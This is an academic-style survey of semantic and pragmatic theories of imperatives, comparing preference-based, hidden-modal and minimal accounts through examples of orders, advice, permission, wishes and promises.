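It sounds odd to say "Call him at home! I don't want you to", even if the speaker adds that the man won't mind the call. This suggests that imperatives carry speaker endorsement, an implication that the speaker in some sense favours the content. With an order or a wish, this implication could simply come from the speaker's reason for speaking, so Condoravdi and Lauer test it on advice from someone with no stake in the matter.

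Condoravdi and Lauer imagine a person asking how to get into a building. The reply "Officially, you are not allowed to but just go through this door" is natural, but "I don't want you to but just go through this door" is odd. It is also natural to say that the only way in is through this door and then add "But I don't want you to go." So a speaker can use an imperative to recommend something that is against the rules, but not something the speaker objects to. The speaker can still describe a way in while objecting to its use. Condoravdi and Lauer conclude that some speaker preference is part of the conventional meaning of imperatives. This evidence also counts against Wilson and Sperber's account, on which it should be enough that going through the door is desirable to the person asking.

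However, the argument may show less than this, because "I don't want you to" usually means "I want you not to" in English. The examples rule out a speaker who opposes the action, but not one who has no preference about it. In 2009, Magdalena Kaufmann and Stefan Kaufmann proposed such a condition, which requires only that the speaker's wishes do not, on balance, favour the opposite of the content. Condoravdi and Lauer reply that this is too weak to explain the two pleas about rain. A speaker torn between the picnic and the hike has no overall wish against either outcome, so the condition would allow both imperatives. Their case for an actual preference therefore depends on both the endorsement and consistency arguments.

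They also consider the condition too strong for reluctant permission. A speaker can say "OK, go through this door" and add "I wish you would not". The speaker still has the earlier wish, but it no longer determines what he or she is prepared to accept. The distinction between effective preferences and other desires allows for such cases.

Kaufmann and Kaufmann doubt that endorsement has to be part of the imperative's meaning. They cite Anette Frank's observation that a similar conflict occurs with *should*, since it is odd to tell someone "You should go to Paris" and then say that going is not advisable. Yet *should* can also describe what other people's preferences or rules require. This suggests that a sentence can convey endorsement in a particular context even if the speaker's preference is not part of its fixed meaning.

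They also answer a 2017 argument by Condoravdi and Lauer. A friend can sensibly tell someone who hates logic but is thinking of studying semantics, "If you want to do semantics, you have to study logic. So don't even think about it." The advice becomes odd if "study logic" replaces "you have to study logic". Condoravdi and Lauer explained that a speaker who uses the imperative signals that neither the goal nor the means conflicts with the speaker's preferences, and the next sentence contradicts this.

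Kaufmann and Kaufmann imagine a different friend, who thinks that studying logic is good for people and supports the plan for that reason. It is still odd for this friend to say "If you want to do semantics, study logic. So yeah, do semantics," even though the preferences no longer conflict. The version with "you have to" is again natural. They conclude that a conditional imperative does not work as a reason for or against adopting the goal it mentions. This undermines the argument from conditionals, but it does not explain why "Call him at home! I don't want you to" is odd.

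### Why an imperative cannot be a lie

If someone says "I want you to give me an aspirin!", the hearer can reply, "No, you don't, you are lying." That reply makes no sense after "Give me an aspirin!" Neither does "I don't believe you, you don't really want me to give you one", so the difference does not depend on the word *lie*. Condoravdi and Lauer compare the imperative to "I order you to administer this drug". A hearer cannot accuse the speaker of lying about having given this order, because the speaker gives it by saying those words.

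On Condoravdi and Lauer's account, uttering an imperative likewise creates the commitment that makes it true. In the version they use for most of the paper, an imperative expresses the proposition that the speaker is publicly committed to an effective preference for its content. Uttering it publicly commits the speaker to believing this proposition. Condoravdi and Lauer assume that anyone publicly committed to believing that he or she has such a commitment does have it, so the speaker's claim about the commitment cannot be false.

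Speakers do not always have the preferences they express. A person might ask for an aspirin without wanting one, perhaps to find out where someone keeps their medicine. The speaker is still committed to acting as though the preference were real. Condoravdi and Lauer call this effect "automatic sincerity", though it guarantees only the commitment.

Kaufmann has argued that misleading advice is an example of an insincere imperative. Suppose a traveller asks how to get to San Francisco, and a man who wants to keep him away replies "Take the Southbound train!", knowing that it goes somewhere else. Condoravdi and Lauer agree that the man misleads the traveller, but they locate the falsehood in the implied claim that the train goes to San Francisco. This seems right, because if the traveller later says that the man lied to him, he probably means about the train and not about what the man preferred.

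Another difficulty is explaining why imperatives can't serve as reminders. Kaufmann and Kaufmann point out that someone can remind others of a preference they all know about by saying "As we all know, I want you to leave", but not by saying "As we all know: Leave!" If the imperative also expresses a proposition about the speaker's preference, they find it unclear what prevents this use.

Condoravdi and Lauer offer another version of the account that may avoid this problem, in which the content of "Leave!" is only that the addressee leaves. A separate convention commits anyone who utters an imperative to an effective preference for its content. The speaker then makes no claim about the commitment, so there is no such claim for others to already know or call false. Condoravdi and Lauer consider the two versions equivalent and see no decisive reason to choose between them, but the reminder example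 gives some reason to prefer the one with a separate convention.

*A preference semantics for imperatives* (Starr 2020) moves further from treating imperatives as descriptions. In Starr's theory, as Kaufmann and Kaufmann explain it, an imperative changes a ranking of possibilities shared by the whole conversation, so "Leave!" is not treated as a report about the speaker. But they find that the theory does not adequately explain how the shared ranking affects what speakers do, and that it does not yet rule out the odd combinations they discuss. "I don't want you to" is a problem in Condoravdi and Lauer's theory because there the preference is the speaker's own.

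### The hardest uses

Disinterested advice, such as the stranger's "Take the train", is hard to explain on this view. Condoravdi and Lauer propose that the stranger adopts the traveller's goal by default, as a very weak preference of his own. Offers raise a similar problem. Kaufmann and Kaufmann observe that a casual host can naturally say "Have another cookie", while "I want you to have another cookie" would be much too insistent. Condoravdi and Lauer treat such offers as depending on what the guest wants, and permission as a change in the speaker's preferences.

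Wishes seem easier for this view to explain, since they may express only a preference. Condoravdi and Lauer predict that an imperative can express a wish when the addressee cannot control the outcome and no other effective preference conflicts with it. "Win the lottery" seems to meet both conditions, but Jary and Kissine deny that it can be a good wish. The indifference use is even harder to explain. A passenger who tells a driver "Go right! Go left! I don't care" utters two incompatible imperatives without changing their mind, and openly denies preferring either direction.

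## The view that imperatives say what is best by some standard

The stranger in Palo Alto may not care whether the traveller takes the train, but his "Take the train" conveys that the train is the best choice for someone who wants to reach San Francisco. "You should take the train" would have conveyed much the same. Kaufmann's *Interpreting Imperatives* (2011), a revision of her 2006 dissertation, builds a theory on this likeness. She proposes that an imperative contains an unpronounced modal verb, roughly "must" or "should", and that speakers can use it only where saying so makes it so. She uses the hidden modal to explain the many uses of imperatives, and the restriction to explain why speakers cannot use them to describe things.

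### One modal, several standards

On the usual analysis of modal verbs, which Kaufmann adopts, context supplies two things. One is a range of possibilities that the circumstances leave open. The other is the *ordering source*, the standard that ranks these possibilities from better to worse. "You should take the train" is true if the addressee takes the train in all the possibilities that rank highest. As Eckardt (2011) restates the proposal, "Freeze!" has this meaning:

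∀w [BEST-WORLDS(w, w₀) → FREEZE(A, w)]

Here w₀ is the actual world, w is any way things could go from there, and A is the addressee. In words, A freezes in all of the best possible futures.

The traveller in Palo Alto could take the train, take a bus, walk or stay where he is. If the standard is only that he ends the day in San Francisco, the bus may rank as high as the train, and then it is not true that he should take the train. If the standard also favours arriving soon, the train may rank above all the other options. People who give directions usually fill in such details without asking.

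A different standard gives the same words a different force. When the manager says "Take the train", the standard is the manager's orders, and the employee takes the train in every future that complies with them. When the passer-by says it, the standard is the visitor's goal of getting to San Francisco. If a woman hears that the roads have iced over and mutters "Take the train" about her husband, who left the house an hour ago, the standard is her own wishes. *A compositional take on directive microvariation* (Kaufmann 2022) adds invitations such as "Have a seat", where the standard is the addressee's desires, and "Sure, go ahead, close it", where it is the addressee's goals. Some versions of the theory start from a hidden "may" instead, including one in *Exhaustive Imperatives*, which Kaufmann wrote under her earlier name, Schwager.

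This makes disinterested advice much easier to explain than it is on Condoravdi and Lauer's account, because the stranger does not have to adopt the traveller's goal.

### When saying so makes it so

If a lecturer tells a class "The assignment must be in my mailbox by noon", she sets a deadline. If a student later repeats the sentence to a friend who missed the class, he only reports one. Linguists call the lecturer's use of "must" *performative* and the student's *descriptive*. According to Condoravdi and Lauer, Hans Kamp considered two explanations of the difference in 1978. Either "must" has two meanings, or it has one meaning and the situation makes the difference. Kaufmann chooses the second explanation, so she has to specify what is special about the lecturer's situation. Her conditions are as follows, each with a sentence that fails it:

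1. The speaker is an authority on the standard, and counts as knowing perfectly what it requires in the circumstances. Someone who says "I think you have to take the train, but check with the office" is not.
2. The outcome is still open. As far as the speaker knows, the content might or might not have come about without the utterance. "You have to go to confession, but I know you won't" fails here.
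3. The standard concerns what to do. It consists of rules, wishes or goals. "You must be tired" ranks possibilities by how likely they are, so it has no counterpart among imperatives.
4. Everyone in the conversation accepts the standard as a guide to the decision at hand. A colleague who says "According to the handbook you have to take the train, but nobody does" is not offering the handbook as a guide.

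The lecturer meets all four conditions. Her students assume that she knows her own requirements, so they cannot suppose she is mistaken about the deadline. They also accept that her requirements determine when they hand in their work. Once she has spoken, they know what to do and have no description left to check against the facts.

On Kaufmann's account, an imperative presupposes the conditions, meaning that the speaker takes them for granted, just as someone who says "She has stopped smoking" takes for granted that she used to smoke. If one of the conditions fails, "Take the train" is out of place, though "You must take the train" can still serve as a description. Thus a guidebook can tell readers that, according to local custom, they have to take exactly two lumps of sugar, but "According to local custom, take exactly two lumps of sugar" is odd.

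The fourth condition needs an exception for wishes, because the woman in the icy-roads example is not helping anyone make a decision. Kaufmann therefore distinguishes *practical* contexts, in which the addressee has a decision to make and the imperative resolves it, from *expressive* ones. If the context cannot be understood as practical, the standard has to be what the speaker prefers. Kaufmann acknowledges that her account "has to resort to" this fallback. It weakens the claim to a single explanation, since the link between imperatives and decisions now holds for every use except wishes.

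### The evidence from modal verbs

The main argument for the view is that modal verbs have a similar range of readings. "You have to take the train" can be an order from the manager or advice from the passer-by, and nobody concludes that "have to" is two words that sound alike. If imperatives contain a modal, the explanation that linguists already need for modal verbs also covers the variety of imperatives. Condoravdi and Lauer reject the theory but call it the most successful account of this variety that they know of, apart from their own.

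Listeners can also draw modal conclusions from imperatives. If someone says "Take the train!", a listener can conclude that, according to that speaker, the addressee should take it. Kaufmann (2014), in *Fine-tuning natural language imperatives*, adds that people reason with imperatives and modal statements in similar ways. If a certain grammar of Japanese is on the desk, it follows from "Take any book that is on the desk" that the addressee is to take the grammar. The same inference works with "You should take any book that is on the desk".

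Some languages allow imperatives inside larger sentences, where their likeness to "should" sentences is easier to see. Slovenian speakers can use an imperative verb where English needs "should", as in "He said that you should listen", and even in a relative clause, as in "This is the wine you should drink". Kaufmann points out that a modal analysis extends naturally to such sentences, whereas theories on which an imperative does not express a proposition need further assumptions about how it combines with the rest of the sentence.

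Another piece of evidence is that it is odd for a teacher to say "Turn your final paper in by the end of the exam period, but I don't know if you will." In 2019, the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern noted that the same addition is odd after "You must turn in your final paper" and "I order you to turn in your final paper". His explanation is that someone who gives an order has to act towards the addressee as if it will be obeyed, however the order is worded.

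Kaufmann agrees that the clash is between two conversational moves, but argues that the choice of words matters too. A lawyer whose client asks about his legal obligations can say "You have to report your liability, but I don't know if you will." The same remark is odd with "must" unless the lawyer names a source such as the tax code. It is odd with an imperative even if the lawyer names a source. In work with Stefan Kaufmann, Teruyuki Mizuno and Muyi Yang, she finds the same contrast between two Japanese modals, *nakereba naranai* and *beki*.

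| Form | Can the speaker add "but maybe you won't"? | And after naming a source for the requirement? |
|---|---|---|
| "have to", *nakereba naranai* | Yes | Yes |
| "must", *beki* | No | Yes |
| Imperative as a main clause | No | No |

The pattern answers an obvious objection to the theory, that its conditions on use exist only to stop the hidden modal from behaving like a real one. "Must" and *beki* also tend towards performative use, though less strongly than imperatives. However, the evidence is linguists' judgments about a fairly small number of sentences, and a theory without a hidden modal could probably accommodate it by tying imperatives to the same conversational moves.

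There is some independent support for the fourth condition, that an imperative has to resolve the addressee's decision. In a well-known puzzle, rescuers know that miners are trapped in one of two shafts, but not which, and have to choose a shaft to block against a flood. Kaufmann observes that "Find out where they are and block that shaft" is a good answer to the question of which shaft to block. It is odd to tell the rescuers "Block the shaft the miners are in" and then express doubt that they can find out which shaft that is, although "You'd have to block the shaft they are in" can precede the same doubt. The condition would explain these judgments, because an instruction that the rescuers may be unable to apply does not settle their decision.

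Imperatives do not match modal verbs perfectly. Kai von Fintel and Sabine Iatridou objected in 2017 that speakers do not use modals of necessity to invite someone or to go along with what someone else wants. Someone asked "Can I open the window?" can reply "Sure, open it" but hardly "Sure, you must open it". Kaufmann accepts this for "must" but finds it less clear for "should", since a host might well say "You should have a cookie!" She concludes that each modal has its own restrictions, which linguists still understand poorly. She may be right, but this makes the comparison with modal verbs less informative, because any mismatch could count as another restriction.

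### Conflicting standards

Condoravdi and Lauer's objections mostly come from the theory's attractive feature that the standard can vary. A parent could say "Stay inside all day!" by the rules of the house and "Go out and play" by the wishes of the child, and both could be true at once, yet a parent who says both sounds as if they have changed their mind.

The book's fourth condition requires the speaker and addressee to consider the standard relevant to the decision. Condoravdi and Lauer find this unclear. If it means that the speaker wants people to go by the standard, Kaufmann's theory is open to her criticism of theories based on preferences. If it means something weaker, the condition does not explain why "I don't want you to" sounds wrong after an imperative.

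In her 2022 version, Kaufmann spells the condition out. A standard is *decisive* if the participants have agreed to choose by it, and she draws three consequences from this:

- If an action is best by the standard, no participant has an effective preference against it.
- A participant who has to make the decision tries to find out what the standard requires.
- On learning what it requires, that participant tries to do it.

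The first consequence gives a middle position between Condoravdi and Lauer's alternatives, since a speaker may be neutral about the action, as the stranger is about the train, but may not oppose it. It also explains the parent's case, because the parent would have to treat two standards with opposite results as the agreed guide to the same afternoon. The two pleas about rain need a different treatment, because nobody is deciding about the weather. Kaufmann now takes the standard for wishes to be the speaker's effective preferences, a notion she borrows from Condoravdi and Lauer, so the pleas conflict for the same reason as in their theory.

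### Lies

If "Give me an aspirin!" expresses a proposition, a speaker should be able to express it while knowing it to be false. The authority condition explains why the hearer cannot reply "You are mistaken", but it does not rule out lying. People are also authorities on their own wishes, and they can still lie by saying "I want you to give me an aspirin". Kaufmann can appeal to a general expectation that cooperative speakers are sincere, but Condoravdi and Lauer answer that people lie precisely where cooperation is limited.

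Kaufmann comes closest to a reply in her later work, where she distinguishes expressing a proposition from asserting it. On Robert Stalnaker's influential account, an assertion adds a proposition to the *common ground*, which is what the participants jointly take for granted. Kaufmann holds that imperatives do this too, but that it is not enough to make an utterance an assertion. She notes that Stalnaker did not offer it as a definition of assertion. She therefore takes the reply "That's not true" to test whether a speaker has made an assertion, rather than whether the sentence expresses something true or false.

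The same reasoning would cover "You are lying". It works less well for "I don't believe you, you don't really want me to give you one", which is just as odd after the imperative but does not accuse anyone of a false assertion. Kaufmann could point out that the standard for a command is the speaker's orders, not the speaker's wishes. The speaker creates the order by giving it, so the hearer has nothing to disbelieve.

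That answer does not work for the misleading "Take the Southbound train!", since the speaker does not create the traveller's goal or the timetable. Condoravdi and Lauer's view of this case has the advantage of treating all imperatives alike. But on Kaufmann's account, the speaker expresses the proposition that taking the train is best for getting to San Francisco, and the traveller's complaint is also about the train. The example does not clearly favour either side.

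Nate Charlow objected in 2014 that the distinction between expressing and asserting does not go deep enough, because people not only do not assert imperatives but cannot think of them the way they think of propositions. Kaufmann replies that Charlow assumes that an expression's role in thought comes before its role in conversation, and that this role depends mostly on its main content and not on what the speaker presupposes. She asks for independent arguments for both assumptions.

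### Promises

The objection about promises also concerns the choice of standard. If speakers can rank possibilities by their own desires, Condoravdi and Lauer see no reason why they could not also use their own plans. "Be at the airport at noon!" could then mean that the addressee is at the airport at noon in every future that fits the speaker's plans, and the speaker could use it to promise to get the addressee there.

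The fourth condition, as they quote it from the book, mentions a decision but doesn't specify who has to make it. The 2022 version specifies that in a practical context the addressee makes the decision, and that each option must be something the addressee might try to bring about and would bring about by trying. So even if the standard is the speaker's plans, the sentence guides the addressee's choice, which makes it an instruction to go to the airport. The same definition is also relevant to Condoravdi and Lauer's complaint that the theory allows too many wishes.

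The account still has a gap when the addressee has no decision to make. Suppose a father lifts his sleeping daughter into the car and whispers "Be at the airport at noon!" She cannot try to do anything, so the context counts as expressive and the standard is the father's effective preferences, those that guide what he does next. The conditions so far do not rule out that his whisper is a promise to drive her there, although it plainly is not one. To exclude this reading, Kaufmann would need something like Condoravdi and Lauer's extra condition that the content can come about without further action by the speaker.

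## The view that the meaning is minimal and context supplies the force

Kaufmann gives "Take the train" nearly the same meaning as "You should take the train" and then needs conditions of use to distinguish the two sentences. Since 2004, Paul Portner has developed an account without the modal, in which the imperative means only the thing to be done and everything else comes from the conversation.

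Some differences between imperatives and modal sentences favour this approach. Roberts (2023), in *Imperatives in dynamic pragmatics*, notes that people can say "Unfortunately, you must go to bed!" but not "Unfortunately, go to bed!" The two also differ under negation, since "You needn't go out" means that going out isn't obligatory, but "Don't go out!" can only be used to tell someone to stay in. If the imperative contained a hidden "must", we would expect "Don't go out!" to have the "needn't" reading too.

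### A property and a list

In Portner's theory, a declarative stands for a proposition, which is true or false, and a question stands for the set of its possible answers. An imperative stands for a *property*, something a person can have or lack, and restricts it to the addressee. "Take the train" stands for the addressee's property of taking the train. A property is neither true nor false, so someone who replies "That's not true" to an imperative has nothing to deny.

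Two rules then determine what an utterance does, as Starr sets them out. If a speaker utters a full sentence that stands for a proposition, the proposition joins the common ground. If the sentence stands for a property, the property joins the addressee's *to-do list*, the record a conversation keeps of what each participant is to do. Charlow (2011), in *Practical Language*, writes the second rule roughly as follows:

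T′(A) = T(A) ∪ {p}

T(A) is the addressee A's list before the utterance, T′(A) is the list afterwards, and p is the content of the imperative. Charlow treats the items on the list as propositions, which doesn't affect how the list grows.

The second rule also explains why "Be at the airport at noon!" cannot be a promise. The property of being at the airport applies to the addressee, so it goes on the addressee's list, not the speaker's. Korean has a related form for promises, which stands for a property of the speaker. The preference and modal theories both need an extra condition to rule out promises.

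The list also ranks possible futures. One future is at least as good as another if it satisfies every item on the list that the other satisfies. The addressee must do something if they do it in all of the best futures, and may do it if they do it in at least one. Suppose an assistant's list contains only "post the letters", and her employer adds "water the plants". If she can do both, she now does both in all of the best futures, so she must do both.

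The list can handle conflicting demands because it keeps its items separate. In David Lewis's 1979 model, each command removes all the futures in which it goes unfulfilled. If a parent has told a child to keep her promises and never to harm anyone, and one day the child cannot do both, Lewis's model leaves her with no permitted future. On Portner's account, a future in which she keeps her promise satisfies one item and a future in which she avoids harm satisfies the other. Neither future ranks above the other, so she may choose either. However, the ranking cannot record that avoiding harm matters more.

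Portner also uses conflicting items to explain some permissions. A foreman orders a labourer to carry rocks on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, but on Tuesday he says "Take tomorrow off!" The list now includes both working on Wednesday and having Wednesday off, so the labourer may do either. Without the earlier order, the same words would typically have obliged him to stay away. Charlow objects that many permissions do not follow a prohibition. Portner suggests that in such cases hearers take a prohibition for granted. If so, someone who hears "It's okay. Have an apple" should be able to protest that nobody had told her she couldn't, but this reply is odd.

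### Duties, desires and goals

Orders and friendly advice make different claims on the addressee, so Portner divides the to-do list into sections for duties, desires and goals. The speaker's grounds for uttering the imperative determine which section it goes into. In his reconstruction of the scheme, Charlow groups desires and goals together because the difference between them does not matter for his purposes.

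| Use | Speaker's grounds | Section |
|---|---|---|
| Order | To further the speaker's own goal, with authority over the addressee | Duties |
| Request | To further the speaker's own goal, without authority | Duties |
| Advice | To help the addressee achieve a goal | Desires or goals |
| Instruction | To help the addressee achieve a goal, as someone who knows more about how to do it | Desires or goals |
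| Invitation | To help the addressee achieve a goal that the speaker has the authority to block | Desires or goals |

The manager's "Take the train" therefore adds to the employee's duties, while the passer-by's adds to the visitor's goals. The sentence means the same thing in both cases. The sections do not separate orders from requests, so that distinction has to come from the speaker's authority.

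The sections also help Portner explain facts that Kaufmann takes as evidence for a hidden modal. If a friend says "Hire an attorney" and the addressee accepts, hiring an attorney goes on the list. The relevant section is also part of the standard for judging what the addressee should do, so "You should hire an attorney" becomes true. The inference from the imperative to the modal sentence then depends on the conversation, not on a modal inside the imperative.

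There is a little evidence that speakers tend to stay within one section. If someone says "Be there at least two hours early" as an order, it is odd to add "Then, have a bite to eat" as permission. Roberts finds this similarly odd when the first sentence is "You must be there at least two hours early", but she reports that one reviewer of her paper did not share these judgments.

### Proposing an addition

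When a host says "Have a drink!", the guest can decline. In a similar example from Charlow, someone offered a piece of fruit says "No, thank you", and the host replies "Alright then". But if the host's imperative puts having a drink on the guest's list, and the list records what people are committed to doing, the guest is committed to drinking before he answers.

Portner's account can avoid this result if a speaker who uses an imperative only *proposes* an addition to the list. Assertions are similar, since a statement joins the common ground only if the other participants accept it. Roberts, in *Conditional plans and imperatives*, describes Portner's rule this way, saying that a direction goes on the list if the addressee accepts it. The guest who says "No, thank you" rejects the proposal, so his list stays the same.

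This reply needs an account of who can reject a proposal. In another of Charlow's examples, a student says that she wants to make more progress on a paper, and a friend tells her "Talk to your advisor more often." She answers that her advisor hates her, and the friend drops the suggestion. On Charlow's reconstruction, the friend drops it because the student is the authority on her own desires. A private has no such authority over his duties, since he could then escape any order by rejecting it.

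The reply also does not help with people who accept advice, because accepting it does not commit them to acting on it. The student could say "Sure, okay" and then see her advisor no more often than before. She might be foolish, but she would not have broken a commitment, as she would have if she had promised. Portner could answer that the advice went into the section for desires or goals, which people often leave unfulfilled. But then an item can be on the list without the person being committed to doing it, and the theory has to explain what it means for an item to be on the list. Charlow himself describes the commitment as holding "in some nebulous sense". He also objects that someone may ask for directions out of curiosity, with no goal for the answer to serve.

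### The strongest endorsement the context allows

Kai von Fintel and Sabine Iatridou (2017) keep Portner's simple meaning but do not assume that every imperative updates the to-do list. They argue partly from the acquiescence and indifference uses, in which the speaker does not seem to want any particular action. They describe theories of imperatives as packages that combine a meaning with an account of what utterances do in conversation. Because they put so little into the meaning, their account of what utterances do has to explain more.

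The main principle is that an utterance conveys the strongest endorsement the context allows. If someone says "Open the window!" out of the blue, nothing suggests a weak endorsement, so the hearer concludes that the speaker wants the window open. If the hearer has just asked permission to open it, the same words convey a much weaker endorsement.

This principle could help explain the clash that Portner noticed between incompatible imperatives. Condoravdi, Jarvis and Jeong, in *Endorsement of inconsistent imperatives*, consider this clash difficult for theories with weak meanings. "Go right!" clashes with a later "Since you like the scenic route, go left!" if hearers take the speaker to strongly endorse both. But the second imperative is openly based on what the addressee likes, so it is unclear why hearers don't assume a weaker endorsement and avoid the conflict. The answer depends on what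 it means for a context to "allow" an endorsement.

A more basic complaint is that the theory leaves the weaker strengths undefined. A speaker can want something, recommend it or merely not mind it, and the principle does not specify which of these count as endorsement or how a hearer would get from one to the next. The weakest strength matters most. If it is no endorsement at all, a speaker should be able to say "I don't want you to but just go through this door", which Condoravdi and Lauer find odd. If it rules out opposing the action, the theory must explain where this limit comes from. Including the limit in the imperative's conventional meaning would make that meaning less minimal.

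In 2018, Portner proposed a more specific rule based on intonation. According to Condoravdi and colleagues, under this rule a speaker who uses an imperative with falling pitch proposes to commit to treating its content as a priority. They object that a speaker can say "Go right! Go left! I don't care" with falling pitch on both imperatives and still express indifference.

### Plans and circumstances

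Roberts also takes the imperative to stand for a property of the addressee, but she replaces the to-do list with a richer record of people's goals and plans. By default, someone who utters an imperative proposes that the addressee adopt a plan to do what it describes. Drawing on the philosopher Michael Bratman, she distinguishes intentions from both beliefs and desires. People can intend only their own actions, so a property of the addressee is the right kind of thing for the addressee to intend. This gives a reason for Portner's rule connecting properties with action. It also resembles Jary and Kissine's idea that imperatives produce action representations in the addressee.

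In Roberts's theory, goals have priorities, and some goals serve others. They are also conditional. A teacher who tells a pupil to finish his homework expects him to do so only if he can do it without harming himself or others. Roberts builds this conditional character into the meaning of the imperative. Put simply, "Move!" stands for the property of being an addressee for whom the following holds:

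applicable circumstances ⊆ circumstances in which the addressee moves in good time

The symbol ⊆ means that every circumstance of the first kind is also of the second. A future circumstance is *applicable* if the addressee can still do the action and doing it would serve the addressee's goals at that time better than not doing it.

These goals can change after the speaker has spoken. In one of Roberts's examples, a mother says "Go visit Aunt Agatha!" so that Agatha will have company. While waiting for the flight, her child decides to bring Agatha to Chicago for a visit and a concert instead. This achieves the mother's purpose, so the child can drop the trip in good conscience.

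The meaning Roberts gives imperatives is less minimal than Portner's, because a statement about *all* applicable circumstances contains a modal. In her earlier paper she said her account had no modal as such, but in 2023 she accepted one about future possibilities, not obligations. Any obligation comes from the addressee accepting the direction and adding it to their goals.

This modal makes conditional imperatives easier to explain. In "If you're hungry, have some cheese and crackers", the *if*-clause narrows the applicable circumstances, whereas Portner's rule only adds a property to the list. The conversation can also supply a condition. Suppose two crooks are planning a robbery, and one asks what he should do if the cops arrive. If the other replies "Start shooting", he means if the cops arrive, not right away.

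The question under discussion can also change the force of an imperative. If a tenant asks what the landlady demanded, the person who took her message can answer "Pay your rent by Monday". The tenant understands this as the landlady's demand, not an order from the speaker.

Roberts uses goals to explain differences that Portner explains with sections of the list. When a boss tells an employee who is often late "Tomorrow get to work on time!", the relevant goals are to keep the job and to please the boss in order to keep it. When a hostess says "Have a cookie", the relevant goals include pleasing the guest and not imposing on him. The guest therefore understands her as suggesting that he eat one if he wants to.

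This condition partly answers the problem about accepting advice and invitations. If the guest accepts a cookie but then loses his appetite, he has not broken a commitment, because the circumstances in which he was to eat it no longer apply. The condition doesn't help as much with the student, who presumably still wants to make progress on her paper.

The condition may also make orders too easy to fulfil. If a soldier no longer cares about the army or what his sergeant thinks, obeying an order might serve none of his goals. No circumstances would then be applicable, and he would trivially fulfil the order by doing nothing. Roberts could answer that the record includes what people are publicly committed to, so the soldier's duties remain there whether or not he cares about them. But the account would then depend on those commitments rather than on what he currently wants.

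Roberts does not try to explain wishes. She notes that several languages, including Georgian and Turkish, are said to have a separate verb form for them, and she treats "Enjoy the movie!" as a wish that English happens to express with the imperative. Her account of context is more explicit than von Fintel and Iatridou's, but it covers fewer uses.

### What a simple meaning leaves to explain

The minimal view has the advantage that one simple meaning can cover orders, advice, permission and wishes. That meaning includes no obligation or speaker preference, so none has to be removed when a stranger gives directions or a father gives in to his daughter. It therefore easily satisfies Condoravdi and Lauer's rule about what every use must convey. However, *Force and Choice* argues, from how free choice words such as "any" behave in imperatives, that orders and permissions differ in content as well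 as force.

The view needs an explicit theory of how context supplies the force. The rule about the to-do list explains why imperatives cannot be promises, but von Fintel and Iatridou do not apply it to every use, so they need another explanation for why the remaining uses cannot be promises or assertions. A principle about the strength of endorsement does not obviously provide one, since people can strongly endorse what they promise.

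Starr raises a further problem with leaving force entirely to context. In "I'll make the chile and you make the tortillas!", the first half informs the hearer and the second gives a direction, yet Portner's rules apply only to whole sentences. Portner could add a rule that treats each half separately, but it would not work for "Put back Waverly or I'll put back Naked Lunch", said by someone who can't afford all the books the two people have chosen. The speaker is not proposing that both things happen. Starr concludes that an imperative's effect on the conversation must be part of its meaning, so that words like "and" and "or" can combine such effects.

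Roberts replies that in all these examples the speaker is proposing a joint plan. The sentence about the books answers the question of which ones to buy, so "I'll put back Naked Lunch" is an alternative plan, not an assertion. She adds that "or" can connect whole stretches of conversation, as when someone outlines a shopping trip over several sentences and then says "Or stay home and finish your work here." Her reply fits Starr's examples well, but it relies even more on context, which must now determine when a declarative is a proposal as well as what force an imperative has.

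## Permission and indifference: must the speaker favour the act

A father who tells his daughter "All right, take the train" may have hoped that she would stay at home. The theories disagree about whether he must prefer that she go, must only stop opposing it, or need not have any particular attitude towards it.

The question of whether the speaker must favour the act arises when the speaker acquiesces, as in "Sure. Go ahead. Open it!" to someone who has asked to open a window, or makes an offer, such as "Have a cookie, if you like". It also arises when the speaker concedes reluctantly, as in "OK, go to Paris then since you want it so much!", or is indifferent, as in "Go right! Go left! I don't care".

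Even a speaker who permits an act reluctantly has to stop opposing it. Condoravdi and Lauer point out that the speaker of the sentence about Paris can add "But, don't forget, I didn't want you to", but not "But, don't forget, I don't want you to". The dispute is over whether an imperative requires anything more than this.

### Permission as a change in the speaker's ranking

On Condoravdi and Lauer's account, permission typically arises when the speaker has power over the addressee, the addressee wants to do something, and the speaker is publicly committed to an effective preference (one that guides action) for something incompatible with it. Suppose a mother has told her son to stay inside, but he wants to play in the garden. By saying "Okay, go out and play", she shows that she now prefers his playing outside to his staying in.

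In David Lewis's 1979 model, commands shrink the *sphere of permissibility*, the set of futures in which nobody breaks a prohibition now in force. A permission enlarges the sphere, but it is hard to say which forbidden futures should become permissible. A mother who permits her son to go out has presumably not permitted him to go out and throw stones at the greenhouse.

Condoravdi and Lauer suggest that when one person has power over another, the speaker's public preferences determine the sphere. This offers a way to deal with Lewis's problem, because changing one of the mother's preferences leaves the others in place. She still prefers the greenhouse intact, so futures with broken glass stay outside the sphere.

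A concession works the same way, except that the speaker keeps the old preference as a desire that no longer guides action. Condoravdi and Lauer say they know of no other account that captures this.

The window example is different because the speaker may never have preferred the window shut. According to Condoravdi and colleagues, "Open it!" then implies that none of the speaker's preferences conflict with opening the window. The speaker still counts as preferring that it be opened, but only by adopting the addressee's goal by default, like the stranger in Palo Alto. This preserves the claim that every imperative expresses a speaker preference, but a speaker who has adopted a preference in this way is hard to distinguish from one who doesn't mind.

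Kaufmann does not need the speaker to adopt anything, since her theory can rank the options by the addressee's own goals. Oikonomou (2022), in *Detecting variable force in imperatives*, objects that the problem with permission is the strength of the imperative, not whose goals count. "Sure, open it" does not tell the addressee that opening the window is necessary by any standard. Kaufmann accepts a weaker meaning in one kind of case. If someone asks how to save money, "Stop buying cigarettes, for example!" names one of several ways. She suggests that an imperative normally presents its content as the *only* acceptable possibility, and so as necessary, and that "for example" removes the "only". This leaves open why imperatives should normally contain the "only".

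Portner explains some permissions by letting conflicting items stay on the to-do list, but "Bring beer to the party tomorrow! Actually, bring wine!" puts two conflicting items on the list without giving the guest a choice. As Oikonomou reports, Portner concluded that something has to mark an imperative as a permission, such as intonation, a phrase like "if you want", or a special word ending. Von Fintel and Iatridou replied that a theory with such a marker loses much of its advantage over theories with a hidden modal. They appeal instead to weak endorsement, which fits all these examples, though they don't define it.

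Jary and Kissine's notion of giving someone a reason to act fits permission better than it fits indifference. A passenger who says "Go right! Go left! I don't care" gives the driver no reason to choose one direction over the other.

### Is "if you like" a real condition?

Condoravdi and Lauer treat "if you like" in "Take a cookie, if you like" as a literal condition, and paraphrase the sentence roughly as "If you want to take a cookie, I want you to take one". They assume that the same condition is implicit in offers and invitations without "if you like", and in some permissions where the speaker is unsure what the addressee wants. On this account, the speaker's preference for the addressee to take a cookie depends on whether the addressee wants one.

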